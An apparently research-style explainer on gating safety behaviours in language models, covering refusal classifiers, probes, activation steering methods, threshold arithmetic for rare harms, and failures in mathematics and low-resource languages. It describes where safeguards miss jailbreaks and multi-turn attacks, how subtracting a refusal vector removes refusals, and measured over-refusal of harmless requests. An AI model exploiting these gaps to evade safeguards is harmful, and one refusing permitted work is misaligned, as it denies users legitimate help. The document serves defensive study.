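# Conditional safety behaviors in language models: making them act in the right contexts and nowhere else

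## What a conditional safety behavior is, and why rare harms make it hard

A conditional safety behavior is something that a language model, or the software around it, should do in some situations but not others. The most familiar example is refusal, but a system may also attach a warning, correct a false claim, point a distressed user to a helpline, or hand the conversation to a different model. The condition matters as much as the behavior, because a model that refused every request would be harmless but useless.

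A chatbot should refuse to tell someone how to kill a person, but it should tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A keyword filter would fail on this pair because both requests contain the word "kill". The pair comes from *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, a test set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Each unsafe prompt is a safe one changed as little as possible. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs that keep the same named event or institution but change the request, so that one prompt asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. A topic filter would fail on these pairs because both prompts have the same subject.

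### Gate, action and outcomes

A conditional safety behavior consists of a gate, which determines whether the context calls for the behavior, and an action, which the model takes if it does. Target contexts are the situations in which developers want the behavior, and all other situations are off-target. Here the gate has to distinguish the person from the process, and the action is the refusal.

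Replies do not always clearly refuse or comply. Röttger and colleagues count a reply as a full refusal when the model says it will not answer or only offers an alternative to what the user wanted. A partial refusal mixes refusing with complying, as when a model objects that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time there. A system can also fall back to another model instead of refusing. When a classifier fires on a biology request to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). If the classifier was wrong, this harms the user less than a refusal would, since the user still gets some answer.

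With two kinds of context and a gate that either fires or stays silent, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The gate fires | The gate stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Target context ("kill a person") | Correct firing | Under-triggering: the user gets harmful help |
| Off-target context ("kill a Python process") | Over-triggering: the user loses a harmless answer | Correct silence |

Under-triggering means that the behavior fails to occur where it should, whether or not someone was trying to prevent it. In ordinary use, by far the most common outcome is that the behavior correctly does not occur, which is easy to forget in testing.

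Leakage and over-triggering are different faults, though they may look much the same to a user. Over-triggering is an error about one request, in which the gate misclassifies a harmless prompt as harmful. Leakage is a change in behavior outside the target contexts, caused by training the model or by steering it (pushing its internal state in some direction while it runs). For example, a model trained to be guarded about drug doses might also start to hedge about train times. The training has changed the model's manner in general, rather than making it confuse train times with drug doses. A test made of questions that closely resemble drug questions would probably miss this change. When the gate exists only in the model's weights, the two faults are harder to distinguish, and an observer may be unable to tell which one has occurred.

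### Where the gate sits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the previous layer's output to compute a vector of numbers for each token. These vectors are the model's activations, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Activations change with every prompt, but weights change only when the model is trained. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a fairly small set of examples of the behavior the developer wants.

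A system prompt is text that the developer puts before the user's conversation, often with instructions about what to refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can have a large effect on behavior, including on safe requests. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts in XSTest with its original system prompt and 14% without it. A small model from the French company Mistral fully refused only 0.8% of them, but it also complied with more unsafe requests than the other models tested. Adding a guardrail prompt made it safer but raised its full refusals of safe prompts to 9.6%.

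A gate can sit in a separate classifier, in a rule that operates on activations, or in the trained weights. A separate classifier is a second model that reads the conversation and outputs a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes safeguards of this kind for Anthropic's models. A rule on activations needs no second model. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi et al., 2024), the similarity between the model's current activations and a stored direction determines whether the software pushes the model toward refusal. Fine-tuning puts the gate in the weights. The model refuses some prompts and answers others, usually without a separate component that a developer can inspect or adjust.

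Developers often combine these defenses. Fable 5 launched with both trained refusals and classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A probe is a hybrid of the two, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations instead of its text. Operators can adjust the setting on a classifier or probe at any time, but changing when the model itself refuses takes more training.

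### Edit scope, an earlier form of the problem

The split between gate and action has a precedent in model editing, which tries to change what a trained model says on one matter without changing its other answers. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. If the edit is that Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister, a rewording of the question is in scope. So is the question of whether Theresa May holds the office, since its answer follows from the edit. But an edit about the class of one warship should not change the answer to a question about another warship. The paper calls such closely related but unaffected inputs hard out-of-scope inputs.

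The SERAC system leaves the original model unchanged and stores edits separately. Its gate is a scope classifier, which estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the edit with the highest probability reaches 0.5, a second model, the counterfactual model, supplies the action by answering the question based on that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers as before.

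Because the two parts were separate, their errors could be measured separately. On a difficult question-answering test, the counterfactual model was right on 98.7% of the hard in-scope questions, but the scope classifier recognized only 85.5% of them, against 98.5% of the easy ones. On a fact-checking task, the classifier correctly excluded 99.3% of easy out-of-scope claims and 70.6% of hard ones. The models were small by present standards and the exact figures matter little now, but it is still useful to know that most of the errors came from the scope classifier, mainly on hard cases where in-scope and out-of-scope inputs look alike.

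Mitchell and colleagues also measured drawdown, the share of out-of-scope questions on which the edited model's answer differs from the original model's. On the difficult test with ten edits, SERAC had a drawdown of 2.8% and answered 91.3% of in-scope questions correctly. MEND, a method that writes edits into the weights, had a drawdown of 25.5% and answered 47.8% correctly. SERAC can change an unrelated answer only when its gate misfires, but MEND has no gate, so its edits can leak into any answer that depends on the altered weights.

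An edit can therefore succeed and still have the wrong scope. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) examined edits that had succeeded on the original request, in models that handle images as well as text. Only 62.2% of them had the right scope, while 28.6% failed to carry over to related inputs, 7.2% affected unrelated ones, and the remaining 2% showed mixed failures.

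A badly built test can hide all of this. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tried every available action on 1,689 queries from three editing datasets and found none for which leaving the edit unused was the only right choice. Because every query called for the edited answer, a one-line rule that always used the stored edit did exactly as well as a perfect gate. When Singh withheld the relevant edit for half the sample, so that using no edit became correct for those queries, the perfect gate did 4.2 percentage points better than the rule. A safety test made up only of harmful prompts has the same flaw, because a system that refuses everything would pass it.

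### The arithmetic of rare harms

A test also needs the right proportion of harmless prompts, because the contexts that call for a safety behavior can be very rare in real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages indicate possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

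Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, and a gate fires on 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 10 million requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the gate fires on 950 of them. It also fires on about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 16% of the requests it fires on are harmful. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it fires on about 38,000 harmless requests, and only 2.4% of the requests it fires on are harmful.

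The share of firings that are right is the gate's precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula, in which π is the share of all cases that are harmful, TPR the share of harmful cases the gate catches, and FPR the false-positive rate:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With TPR held at 95%, the formula gives the following.

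| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision at FPR 0.05% | Precision at FPR 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 2.4% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 49% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 72% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Published tests tend to fall near the bottom of this table. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents, which are tool-using AI systems that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in the tools' output. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector they trained would rank a random attacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of clean sessions that resembled attacks varied that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%, so precision depends on that share as well as on the attack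 rate.

Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for their classifiers and cite 0.38% for an earlier generation. These are flag rates, the share of all traffic on which the gate fired, rightly or wrongly, so they aren't enough to work out how many of the blocked requests were harmful. The worked example instead treats them as false-positive rates, the share of harmless traffic on which the gate fired. For a rare harm the two rates are close, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 0.05% were the flag rate in the worked example, precision would be 19% instead of 16%.

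A gate with low precision can still be tolerable to use. If errors were spread evenly, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once in 100 days at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and about once in 13 days at 0.38%. But the errors are concentrated among people whose honest work resembles the harm.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the false omission rate, the share of allowed inputs that are harmful. For the gate in the example, this is about 1 in 200,000. The rate is so low partly because harmful requests are rare, since even with no gate it would be 1 in 10,000.

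### Setting the threshold

Most gates that are separate from the model's weights produce a score and fire when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse, so only a better gate can reduce both errors at once.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published figures that show the exchange. Their team at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted sum of error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50. Misses at first had a weight of 1, which the team raised to 5 because the probes were missing too much. These are the results for the probe design they selected:

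| Error | Weight on misses: 1 | Weight on misses: 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 39.38% | 26.25% |

Misses on short prompts fell by about half, and both kinds of false alarm more than tripled. (The new weights may also have changed which of 100 training runs the team kept, so the threshold need not account for the whole difference.)

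How readily a model should block requests depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* is a classic treatment of this problem. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the loss from blocking a harmless request, and C_FN the loss from allowing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_FP, and allowing has an expected loss of p × C_FN, so blocking is better when p exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) applies this rule to medical screening. If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is one third, rather than the one half a naive classifier would use.

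For severe harms the ratio may be far more lopsided. If one missed request is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, the threshold drops to about 0.1%, and the gate should block some requests that are almost certainly harmless. In the worked example, the gate with a precision of 2.4% blocks about 40 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so it is better than no gate only if a miss is worse than about 40 false blocks. For the gate with a precision of 16%, the break-even point is about 5 false blocks.

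Weights on error rates can obscure this judgment. DeepMind's weight on the false-alarm rate is 50, ten times its weight of 5 on the missed-attack rate, but harmless users vastly outnumber attackers. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much under those weights as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts.

Anthropic makes a similar choice openly. It set the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 to fire on some requests that it knew were probably benign. It calls this band a safety margin and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology, Anthropic first blocked almost everything, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had both retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and let through more of the probably benign requests, so the drop does not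 measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

Instead of blocking or allowing a doubtful case, a system can send it for further review. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which concerns filters against poisoned documents in a model's search results, adds this option with a penalty for using it, so that the filter doesn't send everything for review.

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability, and a gate's score often is not. In the medical example, an overconfident model estimates a 23% chance of disease when the true chance is 40%. The estimate falls below the threshold of one third, so the patient goes untreated. The error is much larger when harms are rare. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* identifies the usual cause as calibrating a scorer at one base rate and deploying it at another. Suppose a gate's scores are accurate on a test set where half the requests are harmful, and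 it gives a request a 90% chance of being harmful. In traffic where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence implies a chance of 0.09%.

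## Steering a model's activations only when a condition holds

In its plain form, activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation vector, v is the steering vector, and α sets the steering strength. A common way to get v is to run the model on examples that show some behavior and examples that don't, average the activations of each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If the first group is refusals and the second is compliant replies, v is a refusal vector, and adding it makes the model more likely to refuse while subtracting it makes refusal less likely.

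The formula gives every prompt the same push, whether the user asks for bomb-making instructions or a sum about apples. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the effects on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They hid 100 harmful questions inside seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The unsteered model resisted 48% of the attacks, and with the refusal vector always on it resisted all of them. But it then answered only 4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, down from 92.4%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 81% to 65%. The score of Google's Gemma 2 9B on the same problems fell from 79% to zero. Lowering α does less harm to ordinary answers, but it also lets more attacks through.

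### How CAST decides when to steer

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, is the method of Lee and colleagues. It adds a gate to the formula:

h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) × α × v

The new vector c is the condition vector, a direction in the activations that helps recognize a particular kind of prompt. The function f equals 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't, so the model is unchanged on prompts that fail the condition.

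Lee and colleagues first built a contrast set for each vector. For the refusal vector, they took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and attached 100 typical openings of refusals and compliant replies, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. In one pair, an instruction to explain dark matter might be followed by an apology in one version and "Sure!" in the other. For the condition vector, they had a machine write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, and matched each of these 4,050 prompts with a random Alpaca instruction.

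They then recorded the activations at each layer, averaging them over the reply's opening tokens for the refusal vector and over the whole prompt for the condition vector. To get a direction from these averages, they used principal component analysis, which subtracts the overall average from every example and finds the direction along which the examples then vary most, the first principal component. With two contrasting sets, this direction should separate them. But it could partly reflect topic or style rather than harmfulness, because the harmful prompts were machine-generated and the harmless ones came from Alpaca.

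At run time, the software computes the part of h that lies along c, which is its projection:

proj_c h = ((h · c) / (c · c)) × c

The dot product h · c multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The software then computes the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. The similarity is near 1 if h lies mostly along c and near 0 if hardly any of it does. A step function compares this similarity with a threshold θ.

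Suppose activations had only three entries, with c = (2, 1, 2) and θ = 0.5. The length of c is 3.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| h | (3, 0, 4) | (4, 0, −3) |
| Length of h | 5 | 5 |
| h · c | 14 | 2 |
| Projection onto c | (3.11, 1.56, 3.11) | (0.44, 0.22, 0.44) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Gate | Fires | Stays silent |

If v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 2, prompt A's activations become (3, 2, 4), and prompt B's don't change. A third prompt at (−3, 0, −4), directly opposite A, would also score 0.93, because its projection flips too. The score measures how closely h lies to the line through c, regardless of which way h points along it.

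Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, and the similarities are much smaller. Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, which squashes large values, before they compare it with h. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion weights, the gate uses layer 7 and turns steering on when the similarity is below 0.048. Harmful prompts in this model had lower similarities to the condition vector than harmless ones, so developers have to use data to determine which side of the threshold is harmful.

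A grid search chooses this along with the layer and the threshold, by trying the possible combinations and keeping the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful prompts caught. Because half of the training prompts are harmful, the search picks a threshold suited to traffic with the same proportion of harmful requests.

Once the condition holds, the software adds the refusal vector on every later pass through the model, so a single decision about the prompt applies to the whole reply. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, also score the prompt only once, because the tokens that follow a flagged prompt tend to score as harmful too. A gate that checked each new token would keep triggering and push everything toward refusal.

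### Results on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 unseen harmful prompts and 500 unseen Alpaca instructions. They gave these refusal rates for three of the models:

| Model | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful prompts, with CAST | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
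| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained heavily for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering. CAST brought models with weak safeguards to about that level, with no further training and usually within an hour. Adding more examples helped at first, but performance soon leveled off, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the method's reliance on what the model already represents.

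The harmless half of this test was easy because its everyday instructions came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, and few of them would resemble a harmful request. Even so, if 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, the steered Qwen model would refuse about 240 harmless requests for each harmful one it refused.

These were also open models from 2023 and 2024, most of them with 8 billion weights or fewer. Later tests have mostly used somewhat newer models of similar size, so there is little evidence on how well CAST would work in the strongest current systems.

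### Combining and reversing conditions

A developer may want refusals on some topics only. Lee and colleagues rewrote Alpaca instructions so that they involved sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice. They built a condition vector for each category from 700 training prompts, with the other categories and the harmless originals as the contrast. A rule can then join conditions with "or":

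f = 1 if sim_hate > θ_hate or sim_legal > θ_legal, and 0 otherwise

Each condition can use its own layer and threshold. Letting any one condition trigger steering reduces under-triggering but can increase false alarms. Two conditions that each trigger on 2% of harmless prompts can together trigger on as many as 4%. A rule can also subtract the refusal vector, so that the model answers a category of prompts it used to refuse. Lee and colleagues found that combining rules that add refusals with rules that remove them could weaken the added refusals, because the rules sometimes counteracted each other.

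Reversing the comparison from "greater than" to "less than" makes the gate fire on exactly the prompts it previously skipped. With a reversed health condition, the model answers health questions and refuses everything else. The developer doesn't have to list the topics to refuse, and the model also refused topics absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware.

How well the restriction worked depended on the category. A model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. Lee and colleagues used a separate text-comparison model to measure how far each category's prompts were in meaning from the rest, and restriction worked better for the more distant categories. This is unsurprising, because the gate reduces each prompt to one number and compares it with a single threshold. If questions about contracts and questions about planning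 a fraud produce overlapping numbers, any threshold will misclassify some of them.

### Why CAST fails on mathematics

The most damaging later result for CAST came from mathematics questions, which are clearly harmless. Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and all three models scored 0% on both mathematics tests. Without steering, Llama had scored 81% on GSM8K. With CAST, Llama still answered 90% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound alarming but are harmless, so a test of over-triggering that used only such prompts would have missed the problem almost entirely.

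Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) got nearly the same result in *ALTSTEER*. With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. They had used CAST's own grid search, which chose layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25 for Llama. When they plotted the scores, many of the mathematics problems were on the side that triggers refusal. The search had only separated harmful prompts from everyday instructions, so nothing had determined which side mathematics problems would fall on.

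Both groups were promoting rival methods, so their results call for some caution, but they found the same collapse independently. The collapse doesn't happen in every use of CAST. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) took a version that checks each token and applied it to toxic language instead of harmful requests. On Gemma 3 4B, it cut toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.70%, while the average probability the model gave to correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 0.586 to 0.570.

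One remedy is to compare each prompt with individual training examples rather than with a single vector for a whole category. K-CAST, from Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, stores the activations of every training example. For a new prompt, it finds the k stored examples with the most similar activations and uses their majority label. This method can fit an irregular boundary between categories that no single threshold could.

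Valentino and colleagues used K-CAST to correct a reasoning bias in which models accept invalid arguments because the conclusion sounds plausible. The majority label among the nearest stored examples determined whether to add or subtract the steering vector. Plain steering had not helped two of the models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, at any strength when they answered without worked examples. Conditional steering raised accuracy on models of this kind by up to about 15 percentage points. These results are for logic puzzles, and K-CAST's value as a gate for refusals is still a guess. A nearest-neighbor gate would also have to assign a label to an algebra problem, even if none of its stored examples looked like algebra.

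### Edits that shrink on harmless prompts

Instead of switching an edit on or off, a rule can make its size depend on the activations, so that it fades away on harmless prompts by construction. AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that multiplies the activations:

h' = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues wanted Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. They first collected activations from many harmless prompts and looked for directions in which those activations have almost no component. Together these directions make up the null space. A matrix P keeps the part of h that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. A second matrix, Δ̃, then learns by regularized least squares to turn what remains of the harmful prompts into r. The full rule is:

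h' = h + λΔ̃Ph

If activations again have three entries, and the third is zero for every harmless training prompt, P keeps only the third entry. A harmful prompt at (1, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), which Δ̃ learns to map to r. A harmless prompt at (4, 7, 0) becomes all zeros and gets no edit, however large λ is. But a new harmless prompt at (1, 0, 0.5) becomes (0, 0, 0.5) and gets a quarter of the refusal vector. The guarantee covers harmless prompts that resemble the training sample, but kinds of requests missing from it can still be steered toward refusal. Even for the sample, the protection is approximate, because Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen share of the smallest components as zero.

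The approximation worked well in tests. With AlphaSteer, Llama resisted 91.9% of the jailbreaks, Qwen 97.3% and Gemma 98.2%, while GSM8K scores stayed within three points of the unsteered models'. Compliance with safe XSTest prompts fell by one to three points.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a different ranking. Its method, DSAS, scores each token and adjusts the steering strength to match. DSAS outperformed AlphaSteer on all three models tested, so each method has won the comparison run by its own developers. AlphaSteer's worst result in the DSAS comparison was on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss.

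GAPS selects which entries of the activation vector h to change, whereas ordinary steering changes all of them once the gate fires. GAPS changes an entry only if it reliably distinguishes the unwanted behavior from the wanted one and its current value is more typical of the unwanted one. On Gemma 3 4B, DSAS alone reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, while DSAS with GAPS reduced them to 0.48% under the same limit on lost capability.

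### Capping drift from the assistant persona

Activation capping responds to how the model is behaving instead of what the user has asked. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that runs from role-played characters to a model's default persona, a helpful assistant. Models tended to move away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, and stayed near it in coding and writing. Harmful replies were more common after a model had moved away, although the link was moderate (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Characters about equally far from the assistant, such as an angel and a demon, can differ in whether they give bad advice.

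Capping sets a minimum τ for the position along the axis v:

h' = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

The rule adds only as much of v as is needed to raise h · v to τ. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. If h · v is 12, then min(12 − 10, 0) is 0, and the rule changes nothing. If h · v is 7, then min(7 − 10, 0) is −3, so the rule adds 3v, which raises h · v to 10.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of sample replies, both in and out of character. They applied the cap at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts designed to talk the model into a harmful persona, the rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence held steady.

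The cap acts on some normal states as well as abnormal ones. That 25th percentile is roughly the average for assistant replies. If ordinary replies are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the cap and get a small push. The benchmarks suggest this is harmless, at least in English. The cap also doesn't protect against a harmful request that the model would answer in its ordinary persona.

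### Thresholds that fail in other languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the assistant axis in Qwen3-32B across 31 languages. With the cap calibrated on English, the model's default state was above the minimum in English and below it in all 30 other languages. In those languages, the cap would no longer be conditional. It would steer the model constantly, even in its normal state, and most strongly in the languages with the least text on the web.

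The direction of the axis also differed between languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.969. But when Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one changed the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points. Recalibrating the threshold for each language seems more urgent than finding a new axis.

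Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found much the same with refusals. Three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of web text, such as English and German, but 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harmfulness direction taken from the first group still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the second, usually quite well. But all the prompts' scores along that direction were lower in the second group, so a threshold set on the first could be too high. One or two labeled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

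CAST did poorly in the languages with little web text. Aziz and colleagues score a method by its refusal rate on harmful prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Even with 32 examples of each kind in the target language, CAST averaged 33.6 points. The unsteered models would score about 34, judging by their average refusal rates, so CAST added nothing. Aziz and colleagues' own method scored 54.5. It combines several harmfulness directions in its gate, then adds the main direction if it judges the prompt harmful and removes it if not.

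### Several refusal directions, one effect

CAST and AlphaSteer both rely on a single refusal vector, but models refuse for different reasons: a request may involve a crime, exceed the model's abilities, or leave out necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven refusal directions from different kinds of prompt. The directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to perpendicular.

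Steering along a more specific direction didn't make refusals more selective, so the gate was no less important. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 200 prompts, half of which deserved a refusal. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. With strong steering, Gemma 2 9B refused 92% to 100% of the prompts that deserved it and 93% to 100% of those that didn't, whichever direction they used. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B mostly showed the same pattern, although one direction, taken from incomplete requests, had a weaker effect on both. The choice of direction did change the wording of the refusals. Some directions led to moral objections, others to curt expressions of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

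As steering strength increases, the refusal rate on harmless requests approaches 100% along nearly every direction, so any selectivity has to come from the gate, the condition that decides when to steer. Strength still matters with a gate, because it determines how much damage each false alarm does.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied how many directions are needed to control refusal. For refusals that come from safety training, a single direction was enough both to cause and to remove them, and several different directions each worked about equally well. When models were instructed to refuse everything, removing up to five directions at once did not stop Llama-3.1-8B from refusing harmless questions, and it made Qwen2.5-3B's text incoherent. A single vector therefore seems adequate for making a model refuse harmful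 requests. Rules that subtract a refusal vector to make a model answer are less well supported when the refusal comes from something other than safety training.

### Replacing the gate with the true labels

When a conditionally steered model answers a harmful prompt, either the gate did not fire, or it fired and the steering failed. To separate these errors, the developer can keep the steering action unchanged and replace the gate with the test set's labels, so that the model is steered on every harmful prompt and on no harmless ones. Any harmful prompt that the model still answers is an action error. The difference between this result and the result with the real gate is due to the gate.

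If a rule either adds a vector or does nothing, published results can be enough to work out how it would perform with true labels, without running anything. The model would respond to harmful prompts as it does when steering is always on, and to harmless prompts as it does without steering. The last row below shows this calculation for the Llama-3.1-8B results of Sheng and colleagues.

| System | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K score |
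|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector always on | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Refusal vector with true labels (calculated) | 100% | 92.4% | 81% |

The refusal vector had no action errors on these attacks, so all the damage it did came from having no gate. CAST's entire loss in mathematics is gate error, since a perfect gate would have left the score at 81%. It is harder to tell whether CAST's missed jailbreaks are gate errors or action errors, because CAST used its own refusal vector and the table doesn't show how that vector performs when it is always on.

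The same reasoning applies to the original CAST experiments. Hermes 2 Pro refused 2.4% of harmless prompts with CAST and 1.0% without it, so the gate added 1.4 percentage points. With CAST, the model still failed to refuse 16.7% of harmful prompts. Separating the failures caused by the gate from those caused by the steering itself would require a run in which the prompts' true labels decide when to steer.

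Aziz and colleagues used a similar diagnostic in their work on languages. They distinguished prompts whose harmfulness the model represents too weakly to detect, prompts that their classifier got wrong, and prompts that the model still answered after they added the harmfulness direction. The mix differed between models, so a fix that works for one may do little for another.

Another way to isolate the gate's effect is to apply the same edit with different gates. *REACT* (2026), which steers models during their step-by-step reasoning, compared a gate that read the prompt with one that read a state in the reasoning. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts was almost identical, at 78.75% with the prompt gate and 79.12% with the reasoning gate. But on 500 harmless prompts, the prompt gate fired on 0.8% and the reasoning gate on 4.6%. The comparison comes from a single run.

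Bosco and Srinivasan instead kept the gate fixed and changed what it triggered. Gated steering reduced the success rate of one attack on the model Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5%. When the same detector triggered a canned refusal without steering, the defense worked just as well. If the only aim is to refuse, a probe that blocks the reply can be enough, and the steering vector adds complexity without improving safety.

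### Steering toward a useful alternative

Steering is more useful when the desired action is something other than a flat refusal. Kwon and colleagues' ALTSTEER method tries to make a model decline a harmful request and then suggest something safe. Its refusal vector is the difference in activations between harmful prompts that the model refuses and those it answers. Its alternative vector is the difference in activations between refusals that explain themselves and offer another option, and refusals of one curt sentence. Kwon and colleagues subtract from the alternative vector its component along the refusal vector, which makes the two orthogonal.

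The strengths change as the reply grows. At token i of a maximum of T, they are:

λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) × (1 − √(i/T))

λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) × (1 + √(i/T))

For Llama-3.1-8B, the starting strengths are 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative, and T is 512. By token 128, the refusal strength has halved to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5. The reply should therefore open with a refusal and then move on to something more helpful.

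The gate computes the cosine similarity between the refusal vector and the activations at the end of the prompt in each layer, and fires if the average over all layers is above zero. This avoids CAST's trouble with mathematics, and Llama's GSM8K score only fell from 74.6% to 74.3%. On Llama, the gate detected 76.5% of harmful prompts, and its published precision implies a false-positive rate of about 2%. Averaging matters because a version that used only one layer fired on nearly every prompt in Qwen2.5-7B.

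This gate responds to signs that the model is already inclined to refuse. Because of how Kwon and colleagues built the vector, harmful prompts that the model would answer fall on the non-refusal side of the comparison. ALTSTEER therefore did not raise Llama's refusal rate, which stayed the same or fell by about a percentage point on each of four sets of harmful prompts. It improves the refusals a model already makes, so a developer who wants more refusals needs a different gate.

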